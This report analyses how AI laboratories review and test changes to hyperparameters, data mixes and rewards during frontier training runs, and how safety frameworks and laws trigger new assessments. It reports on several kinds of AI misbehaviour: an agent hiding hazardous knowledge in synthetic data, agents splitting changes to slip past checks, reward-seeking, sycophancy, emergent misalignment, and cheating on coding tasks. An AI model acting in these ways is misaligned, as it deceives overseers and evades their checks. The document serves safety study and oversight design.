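The request to raise life-science text from 2% to 5% has to wait for capability tests. The change would increase total exposure by 60%, well above the 10% limit, and affect all the remaining training. The team could return to the checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens, but if it discovered a problem a trillion tokens later, it would have to discard 5% of the planned run.

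Tests of biological capability exist, but the quick ones are indirect, and the most direct one, an uplift trial, takes a long time. Life-science text also covers subjects, such as virology and laboratory methods, that bear directly on biological weapons. That connection would put the request at the highest level even if the other answers were reassuring.

Waiting for the tests would do fairly little harm. Suppose they take a week, during which the run uses 0.7 trillion tokens on the old mix. To add the same 240 billion life-science tokens over the remaining 7.3 trillion, the team would then need a share of about 5.3% instead of 5%. The reviewer would have to assess the higher share, but the team could still try to improve the model's biology.

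The team could also split the request, keeping virology and laboratory protocols at their planned amounts and adding only text on subjects such as ecology and anatomy. That version might need only an independent review, if the reviewer inspects a sample of the new text instead of relying on its labels. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because general biology could help a model make better use of hazardous material it has already seen.

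### Changes written by AI agents

The scheme assumes that a person requested the change and understands it, which may not be true when an AI agent writes the change. An international group of scientists has proposed a red line under which no AI system may improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval are still unclear.

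A two-day workshop with 20 participants produced recommendations for AI developers. By the time agents do most of the research and engineering, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of training. They should also not let AI systems assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. These recommendations are expert opinion, not evidence that the measures work.

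Clymer and colleagues describe a threat in which an agent with misaligned goals generates large amounts of synthetic training text and hides dangerous knowledge in it. If an agent had assembled the additional life-science text in the example, a reviewer who checked only the percentage and the file names would miss anything hidden there.

The approver should be able to explain, without the agent's help, what will change, what could go wrong and which measurement would reveal it. The person who gave the agent its task counts as the requester, so they cannot approve the result. A second copy of the same model is not an independent reviewer either, because it is likely to miss the same problems.

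AI can still help with review. At Cloudflare, staff must do an additional manual review whenever the AI reviewers flag a possible breach of the coding rules. A laboratory could similarly let an AI reviewer move a change to a higher level but never to a lower one. Such a reviewer is most useful for faults that someone has already written a rule to catch. The checks in *ATTUNE*, for example, caught the wrong learning rate but missed the gradient fault.

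The number of changes agents propose may be a bigger problem than their quality. If agents proposed 200 changes a day and each took 15 minutes to review, the laboratory would need more than six full-time reviewers, who would soon be approving changes they didn't understand. Software therefore has to handle most proposals within tested limits, and agents must not be able to edit those limits. The limit on accumulated changes also matters more with agents, because an agent that trains on or searches for whatever passes the checks may find a way to split a large change into many small ones.

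An outage after an AI-assisted change does not show that AI caused it, since changes written by people also fail. To compare their failure rates, a laboratory has to log who or what wrote every change, including the successful ones. At the FCA's overall incident rate of 1.6%, it would need about 1,400 changes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting that one kind failed twice as often. Few training runs are likely to include that many reviewed changes, so several laboratories would have to pool their records.

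### Whether review becomes a formality

Researchers could reasonably object that sorting and approving changes this way would slow their work and achieve little. DORA's survey supports the first objection, and the FCA's findings on boards give some support to the second. Slow review can even add risk if teams save up their changes and submit them together.

The time this process takes depends mainly on how many changes people have to review. Suppose a run has 200 change requests, of which 160 fall within tested limits, 35 need independent review and five wait for capability tests. Reviewers would examine the last two groups, and at three hours per request they would spend 120 hours over several months, plus the time for the tests. If most requests need review, the limits are probably too narrow, and the team should run more tests to widen them.

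A deadline for reviewers would keep requests from sitting in a queue, but a missed deadline must not count as approval. The night before the Optus outage, Nokia told Optus that the work would go ahead, received no reply, and proceeded. In the proposed scheme, an unanswered request would pass to a named deputy.

A laboratory cannot tell from approval rates whether reviewers are paying attention, as the FCA's figures illustrate. It can find out more by planting faulty requests, just as Amazon's engineers insert known faults to test their checks. One planted request might describe a change as affecting only training speed when it also alters the batch size. Another might put virology papers in a folder labelled general science. The software would block these requests after review, so they could never reach the run.

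If reviewers caught only six of 20 planted faults, the laboratory would know that their approval was weak evidence that a change was safe. Adding a fourth or fifth reviewer would probably not help much, given what happened at Optus. The laboratory would do better to find out why the reviewers missed the faults, give them fewer requests and specific things to look for, and set automatic limits on whatever a program can check.

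## When safety frameworks and laws require a new assessment

The three-level scheme would require capability tests before the example change could go ahead, which no current framework or law clearly does. Most of their triggers apply when a developer releases a model or starts using it internally, so the first compulsory test would probably come after the run had ended. The remaining 8 trillion tokens would take 80 days at 0.1 trillion tokens a day.

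### Anthropic's move away from fixed limits

Anthropic used to set numerical triggers for a new assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. The employee responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

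Effective compute measures a gain in performance by the increase in training compute that would normally produce it. If each doubling of compute adds six points to a test score, a model that gains 12 points has made a fourfold gain in effective compute, even if its developer used no more compute. Effective compute is therefore a better measure than raw compute for the example change, which leaves the run at 20 trillion tokens.

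Anthropic's measure could still miss the change, because the company planned to track a weighted combination of datasets on subjects such as coding and science. If biology scores came out 12 points higher than expected, a measure based only on biology would show the fourfold rise in effective compute. But if biology made up a quarter of the combined score and the other scores came out as expected, the average would rise by only three points, equivalent to about a 1.4-fold rise.

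The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and that the delay let staff improve their elicitation. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed testing.

The version now in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dates from July and has neither the compute limit nor the six-month limit on improvements. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis in two situations:

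- It releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. It then has 30 days to publish.

The internal trigger does not cover biological weapons. If Anthropic's staff used the model from the example run for several months before its release, a jump in its biological skill alone would not start the 30-day period.

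Anthropic also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with the principles it has published for its models. These logs could record the example change, but ordinary biology papers probably would not conflict with those principles.

### Forecasts, releases and material changes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a safeguards report. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any internal agent that substantially extends the frontier, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In the example run, comparing the measured biology score with the predicted 43% would help show whether a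 gain was unexpected.

OpenAI can also test during a run. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company selects a suitable checkpoint and applies the framework to it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. Checkpoints count as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run, so changing the data mix partway through that run would not normally create a new model.

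Google DeepMind checks whether a later version of a model is a "substantial modification". The version needs another full assessment if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Staff compare versions after post-training by origin, size and results on general benchmarks. They may also run a light version of the dangerous-capability tests, but this is optional, so they could miss a gain confined to hazardous biology at this stage.

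| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | None | None in the Preparedness Framework | None |
| Elapsed time | Risk report every three to six months | Six-monthly decision on updating reports for its most capable models | Periodic assessments of misalignment risk, at no stated interval, once a model reaches a certain level of stealth and situational awareness |
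| Forecast | None | Can select a checkpoint for testing during development | Alert levels warn that a model may reach a threshold before the next assessment |
| Release | A significantly more capable model | Every frontier model | First external release of each frontier model |
| Internal use | Significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risk | Agents that substantially extend the frontier | High-risk uses, once a model reaches certain levels |
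| Material change | No separate trigger | Unexpectedly large gains in an update | Two-part test for later versions |

None of the three lists a change to the training data as a trigger.

### Rules in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so carries the strictest duties, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Switching from the original data mix to the new one would not affect this presumption, because both use the same amount of compute.

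The EU's code of practice describes how developers can meet those duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it follows the code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). Under the framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The examples given include further post-training that materially changes what the model can do, but not a change during pretraining.

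Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. It may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed. The example request could give it such a reason, but under this wording OpenAI would still decide whether to run the tests.

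California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a transparency report at or before "deploying any new or substantially modified frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its SB 53 framework, has no separate test for the phrase.

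A change made during training therefore counts only once the developer deploys a model that includes it. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits the pre-training safety procedures and annual outside audits in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill. Anthropic explains that developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. If the example team had not made an assessment, it would have nothing to summarise.

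New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Anthropic groups it with the Californian and European rules that require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A duty to publish a framework would affect the example change only if the developer had promised a test in that framework.

### The example under each rule

Definitions of a modified model matter more after release. Suppose the developer had released the model before training it further on the additional life-science text, and its biology score then rose from 40% to 55%. The table compares that update with the original request at 12 trillion tokens.

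| Rule | Change during pretraining | Same change as an update to a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier policy | Only if the run had passed the fourfold or six-month limit | The same limits apply |
| Anthropic's current policy | No | A separate analysis if Anthropic judges the update significantly more capable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Only if forecasts point to severe risk during development | Yes, if the gain is unexpectedly large and could reach a threshold not yet addressed |
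| Google DeepMind's framework | No | A comparison after post-training, then a full assessment if both conditions hold |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | A lighter test is possible | Yes, if the gain undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
| SB 53 | No | A transparency report if the modification counts as substantial |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |

The finished model would still go through tests before its first release. But if those tests found a dangerous level of biological skill, the team would have to discard 40% of the run to return to the checkpoint before the change. The team might not suspect the change, since the model would also have learned from almost 8 trillion other tokens.

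Several of the update rules are partly circular. The developer has to test a model if its capabilities have changed materially, but often only a test can reveal that they have. Anthropic's 30-day limit similarly starts when the company determines that an internal model poses greater risks, so a company that looked less carefully would face the limit later or not at all.

A model can also improve a great deal without reaching a new trigger. If OpenAI had already rated a model "High" for biology and had safeguards in place, further gains would not trigger the framework again until the model could plausibly reach "Critical".

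### Six months is longer than it used to be

Time-based triggers avoid the circularity, but a fixed interval allows for more change when progress is faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026), METR estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. At that rate, time horizons would become about 3.2 times as long in six months (2^(6/3.6)).

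In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which means growth by a factor of 1.8 in six months. To keep growth between tests at that level, a developer would now have to test about every three months, the interval Anthropic abandoned as too short.

The information in Anthropic's current reports can be even older when readers rely on it. Each report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next may not appear for six months, so the information could be seven months old before it is updated. Time horizons would have grown almost fourfold in that time. The separate analyses between reports should shorten this delay if Anthropic recognises when one is due.

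METR's figure describes progress across successive models, mostly on software tasks. It is therefore most relevant to cyberattack and automated research, and is weak evidence of how quickly biological skill is growing. A released model that nobody changes will not become three times as capable in six months, although better scaffolds may improve its performance.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of progress within a single run. At 0.1 trillion tokens a day, the example run takes 200 days, so a six-month rule would require one test at most. If that test took place just before the change, the run would finish before the next test was due.

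### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether a developer published a report on time and which models it covered, but it is much harder to check a judgement that an update was not "significantly more capable". The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest revision of the company's framework but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

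A reviewer with private access can learn more. In October 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report that covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

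METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is also relevant to training changes, although it did not examine them. A safety argument that depends on limited capability weakens as capability rises. At METR's estimated rate, time horizons would have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2 between July and the date of the review. An unexpected capability gain from a training change would weaken the argument in the same way, but no forecast would have included it.

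Anthropic requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report leaves out information important for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review in other cases. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but the check does not assess whether its conclusions were right.

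### Discretion or fixed triggers

The strongest reason to leave the timing to developers is that fixed measures can be wrong. A compute threshold, for example, would miss the request to raise life-science text, which would not change the amount of compute. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in a policy proposal that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall and that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capability. Fixed schedules can also take staff away from improving the tests, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval.

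Developers sometimes use their discretion to test early. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes internal tests of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. After a few days of results and expert advice, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This example shows that a flexible framework can lead to action before release, but not how often developers choose not to test, which they have little reason to announce.

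Critics of flexibility worry that developers will skip tests when they are inconvenient. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument against pausing unilaterally is less persuasive against testing on a fixed schedule, which is much less burdensome.

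Fixed triggers also make the law easier to enforce. Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking the commitments in its own framework. A regulator could easily prove that a company missed a six-month deadline, but would struggle to prove that it misjudged what "significantly more capable" means. Anthropic's three-day delay illustrates both sides of the dispute, since it probably improved the tests but was identifiable as a breach only because the policy had set a date.

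A developer can use both kinds of trigger for different tests. In the example run, it could commit to automated biology tests every 2 trillion tokens, or about every 20 days, and leave the timing of slow uplift trials to its experts. It could also require a test before any change that exceeds the 10% limit on additional life-science text. This trigger does not depend on someone noticing a new capability, because the team knows in advance how much text it is adding.

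## Testing hyperparameter and data changes before the main run

To test a change before approving it, a laboratory needs to apply it to a separate model, the training equivalent of a canary release. The laboratory can train a small model from scratch, start a branch run from a checkpoint, or keep a second copy of the full model running on the old settings.

### Small models, branch runs and delayed copies

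In a small-model trial, the team trains at least two models from scratch, one on the original mix and one with the change. In the example run, the second model should also copy the timing of the change, with 2% life-science text for the first 60% of its training and 5% for the rest. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. If the main model has 100 billion parameters, training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 0.005% of the main run's compute. The team can run dozens of these trials, but a model this small may be unable to learn the skill they are worried about.

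A branch run tests a change on a copy of the real model. The team copies the checkpoint at 12 trillion tokens, applies the change and trains the copy on 80 billion tokens while the main run continues on the old mix. This uses as much compute as 1% of the remaining training and takes about 19 hours at the main run's speed. The test's weakness is the small amount of new text. The branch trains on 4 billion life-science tokens, compared with 1.6 billion under the old mix. The extra 2.4 billion is only 1% of the 240 billion that the full change would add.

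With a delayed copy, the main run adopts the change while the copy stays on the old data mix, perhaps 0.5 trillion tokens behind. If the team finds a fault when the main run reaches 14 trillion tokens, it can switch to the copy at 13.5 trillion instead of returning to the checkpoint at 12 trillion. This saves 15 days, but the copy has used an additional 1.5 trillion tokens, or 19% of the remaining training. The copy also allows the longest comparison between two full-size models, so it is the best way to find a slow effect. But the main run adopts the change before the team has any results, so a delayed copy cannot replace the tests required before a high-risk change.

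| Trial | Cost in the example | Main strength | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model from scratch | About 0.005% of the run each | Cheap enough to repeat with many seeds and mixes | Skills that only large models learn |
| Branch run | 1% of the remaining training for 80 billion tokens | The real model with its real history | Effects that need more of the new text |
| Delayed copy | 19% of the remaining training over 2 trillion tokens | Long comparison and a quick way back | The main run is already exposed |

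Branches and copies inherit everything that happened before the checkpoint. A fault from the start of training, like the shared random seeds in SmolLM3, would affect both sides of the comparison equally, so the comparison would not reveal it.

### How well small models predict large ones

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide* to test how reliable small trials are, using 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time, with roughly 2% of the compute used for the largest models.

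An accuracy of 80% is useful, since chance would give 50%, but it still means one wrong choice in five. The target model was only about seven times as large as the trial model, a much smaller gap than a frontier laboratory would face. For the same compute, eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking the recipes at one size.

Some tests were far easier to predict than others. For a set of easy school science questions, the researchers could predict the better recipe with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs used. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, their predictions were little better than guesses until they used partly trained models of the target size. None of the ten tests measures a dangerous capability, so a laboratory would have to find out for itself how predictable its biology test is.

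Part of the difficulty comes from counting only right answers. A small model might triple the probability it gives to the correct option, from 5% to 15%, and still choose a wrong one every time, leaving its accuracy at zero. When Magnusson and colleagues measured probabilities instead, five benchmarks, two of them on coding, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.

The thresholds that Gu and colleagues found are a harder problem, because testing a small model below its threshold may reveal nothing about a large one. But they also found that the critical share of the mix follows a power law in model size, so a team could estimate it by testing models of several sizes. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters begins to learn a subject when it makes up 8% of the mix, one with 4 billion at 4%, and one with 16 billion at 2%. The threshold halves each time model size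 quadruples, so the team would expect 1% at 64 billion. The researchers confirmed the pattern on invented biographies and on facts from Wikipedia. Applying it to laboratory methods would be a guess, but a better one than treating a clean result from a single small model as proof of safety.

They also found that when the share is low, a model can learn more facts from a smaller set repeated more often. A model could therefore learn different amounts from two versions of the 5% mix with the same token count. A trial has to use the same documents and the same number of repeats as the main run.

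Random seeds add noise to every comparison. At 1 billion parameters, repeated runs of the same recipe had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tests. At 2 points, the difference between one changed model and one control has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Averaging three seeds on each side reduces that standard deviation to about 1.6 points.

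### Learning rate, final decay and batch size

The learning rate can decide which dataset looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on either a public collection of web text or a version of it with more duplicates removed. At one common learning rate, the original collection gave lower loss and better benchmark scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with fewer duplicates did better on both.

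Their explanation starts with a single update. With learning rate *η*, the loss on test text falls by approximately *ηa* − ½*η*²*c*, where *a* measures how well the direction of the update suits the test text and *c* measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in that direction. Suppose mix A has *a* = 3 and *c* = 4, and mix B has *a* = 2.5 and *c* = 1. At a rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.28 and B by 0.245. At 0.5, A lowers it by 1.0 and B by 1.125. (These rates are much higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic simple.) A team that chose its mix at the low rate and then raised the rate would not have tested either change properly.

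Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate, where the *c* term hardly matters. Across 23 data recipes, this raised the rank correlation between models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters above 0.95, even though they tuned the larger models separately for each recipe. The method is suited to choosing data, but it cannot show what a new learning rate would do, because it works by making the learning rate's effects negligible.

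Most runs end with a decay, in which the learning rate falls to a small fraction of its peak. Updates are large and noisy while the rate is high, and the decay lets the model settle, which usually lowers the loss. A branch that ends at a high rate is therefore not comparable with a finished model. For this reason, Magnusson and colleagues used only the losses of finished models to fit their scaling curves. For choosing between two recipes, though, partly trained models worked as well as finished ones that had used the same compute. Decay thus seems to matter less for choosing a mix than for estimating the final model's capability, which a safety test requires.

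A team can include a short learning-rate decay at the end of a branch, as long as the control gets the same decay. Moving the decay in the main run is a substantial change, because it alters which text the model trains on at a low learning rate. Starting the decay earlier or later could strengthen or weaken the effect of any selected text saved for the end of training.

A larger batch produces fewer updates from the same number of tokens and averages each one over more text. If DeepSeek had doubled its batch size, its run would have had about 224,000 updates instead of 447,000. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the ranking of data recipes depended much less on batch size than on learning rate. This is somewhat reassuring for a team that has lost a group of machines and needs a slightly smaller batch, but the result is about loss in small models, not any particular skill.

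The best learning rate usually changes with model size, so laboratories do not simply copy it from a small model to a large one. One common method, μP, adjusts the rate according to the network's width, so that a value tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one. Rathi and Radford (2026) used it for models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Such rules aim to keep the loss low, but a setting that does so can still change a narrow skill. The best rate also depends on the data, so a rate that transferred well on the old mix may need checking again on the new one.

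### Rewards and traits they do not mention

Reward weights affect a model differently, by changing which of its own answers it learns from. A reward can therefore strengthen a trait nobody intended to reward if that trait is common in high-scoring answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with a formula biologists call the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level after one update is Cov(*ω*, *s*), where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and *ω* is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability.

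Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and an update multiplies the probability of correct answers by 1.2 and of wrong ones by 0.8. An overconfident tone appears in 60% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so 40% of all answers have it. After the update, 60% of answers are correct, and the share with the tone rises to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%. If the team gives correctness more weight, making the factors 1.4 and 0.6, the share rises to 48%. The greater weight doubles the increase from 4 to 8 percentage points, even though nobody rewarded the tone itself.

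The researchers tested the formula on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The share of correct hints varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model wrong hints and checked how far its answers moved towards them. Over 100 updates, the running total from the formula closely matched the measured change.

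A laboratory could use the formula in a trial to see early which traits a new reward weight is strengthening, but it would still have to choose the traits and find a way to score them. The formula gives zero for a trait that none of the sampled answers show, so it cannot be used to predict behaviour that the model has not yet produced.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One of these arguments uses a toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* to hypothesize that reinforcement learning on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about how to earn a high score, for example by working out what the grader will reward, and this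 reasoning can work across many tasks.

Adding tasks could change a model's approach to all of them, even if each new task is harmless. Suppose each success makes a strategy 5% more common, and the run produces 200 successes in total. With a single task, a trick specific to that task and a general strategy grow by the same factor, so a general strategy that starts 1,000 times rarer stays 1,000 times rarer. With the successes split evenly across 20 tasks, each task's trick gets only ten and grows by a factor of 1.6. The general strategy gets all 200 and grows by a factor of about 17,000, which makes it more than ten times as common as any one trick. This example is simplified, because real strategies compete and do not grow at a constant rate.

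Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader. In December 2026 the blogger vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). The two models differ in size, training tasks and much else, so this result does not refute the hypothesis. A laboratory should therefore test its own model rather than assume the effect will or will not appear.

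Reinforcement learning results can also vary greatly between seeds. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes training a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, with the model scoring its own answers. Some of the models claimed to have feelings, some adopted new identities, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. This was a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward probably magnifies small early differences. The spread should be smaller with an outside grader, but a single trial of a new reward is still weak evidence.

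### What removing hazardous text achieved

Experiments that removed text provide the best evidence that the data mix affects hazardous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their simplest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. It removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. In a second version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final phase, and those it classified as harmless were kept. This reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to 4.96%.

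The researchers tested the models on knowledge related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test that does not show the answer options, and their general abilities did not suffer. They also resisted further training on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after training had failed much sooner.

This is weak evidence that the example model would be slow to pick up hazardous knowledge late in training, because the example change would add far more text. It would add 240 billion life-science tokens, almost 800 times as many, and about 20 times as many relative to the length of the run. Most of that text would be harmless, but the example model is likely to be larger and has already trained on life-science text.

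The filtered models could still use hazardous information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, so a trial that tests only what a model remembers would miss part of the risk. Additional biology text could make the example model better at understanding a paper a user provides, even if the model recalls few new facts.

Rathi and Radford studied how the effect of filtering training data changes with model size. They did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they removed medical text and tried to preserve the rest of biology. In their largest model (1.8 billion parameters), removing individual medical words and phrases had the same effect on medical loss as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both effects were weaker in smaller models.

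If adding text has the opposite effect to removing it, a small trial would tend to understate the example change's effect on the full model. In early experiments, the researchers also found that their smaller models scored too low on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had made a difference. A laboratory that ran only such trials would find no problem, whatever the new text contained.

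Even with a large model, developers cannot measure the effect of a data change without a control. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Researchers later improved some of its hazardous abilities by training it on the missing genomes. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much the filter had achieved.

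### Narrow data and broad behaviour

Training text can also change behaviour unrelated to its subject. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Training data normally contains far more harmless text than harmful text, which raises the question of whether the harmless text prevents the effect.

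Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that mixing ordinary data with harmful data can hide the resulting misalignment rather than remove it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful answers and insecure code. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the insecure examples, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with 5%.

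Training on other subjects had similar effects. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations also failed to remove the behaviour caused by the insecure code, although standard tests again found no problem.

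The wording of training prompts matters as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other situations. When the researchers reworded the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The edit changed what the model learned from the same tasks and rewards, though a reviewer could easily mistake it for a change of phrasing.

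This method is called inoculation prompting. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, it removed misbehaviour on ordinary prompts, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation could bring the misbehaviour back, even when they had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. These were small fine-tuning experiments with artificial data, so the percentages do not carry over to a frontier run, but a trial before such a run should still include test prompts that resemble the new data, because general questions may miss what the model learned from it.

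It is hard to predict which behaviours will change. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, megasilverfist and others (2026) trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24. They invited forecasts before publishing the results. The best forecasts scored between about 0.3 and 0.36, where 0 means no information and 0.85 was the highest possible score. These forecasts are too weak to use for deciding which tests to leave out.

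### Effects that a clean trial can miss

Some evidence supports short trials. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven algorithms, final parameters extrapolated from a short early part of training kept over 96% of the reasoning performance. However, Korkmaz (2026) reports in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that, in reinforcement learning more generally, the method that does best with a small amount of data is not always the best with a large amount, and that some earlier research reached wrong conclusions by assuming it was.

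These results are compatible, because a team may be able to predict how far an improvement will continue once it has begun without being able to tell which of two methods will be ahead later. Both studies concern performance on the intended task. A hazardous side effect can be much rarer and may not begin until after the trial ends, much as Azure's servers crashed after passing their health checks.

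Some effects of a change may appear even later, after post-training. A model that has only been pretrained may have learned a laboratory method but be unable to explain it when asked. If the team tests the branches at that stage, the changed model and the control may get the same low score. The difference is easier to see if every branch gets the same brief instruction tuning before the test.

A clean result at one data share may not hold at smaller shares. In the insecure-code experiments, misalignment on some individual questions peaked at a middle share and declined at higher ones. The researchers repeated the key shares with six seeds and still found the decline. A clean trial with 10% life-science text would therefore be good evidence about 5%, but not proof.

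### Testing changes singly, together and by removal

Some side effects appear only when two changes are combined, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o. A team needs four branches to measure such an interaction: a control, one for each change and one with both. Suppose the model agrees with a user's false statement 10% of the time in the control, 11% with change A, 12% with change B and 25% with both. If the effects added up, the rate with both would be 13%, so the interaction accounts for the other 12 points.

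Testing every combination of changes soon takes too much compute. Ten changes, each either included or left out, give 1,024 combinations. If each branch used 1% of the remaining compute, testing them all would take more than ten times as much compute as finishing the run. Testing only the 45 possible pairs would still take almost half of the remaining compute. Teams therefore have to choose a test design that uses less compute.

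| Design for ten changes | Branches, including a control | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singly | 11 | A change that is harmful by itself | Every interaction |
| Together | 2 | Whether the whole package causes a problem | Which change is responsible; effects that cancel out |
| By removal | 12 | A change without which the problem disappears | A problem that any of several changes can cause |

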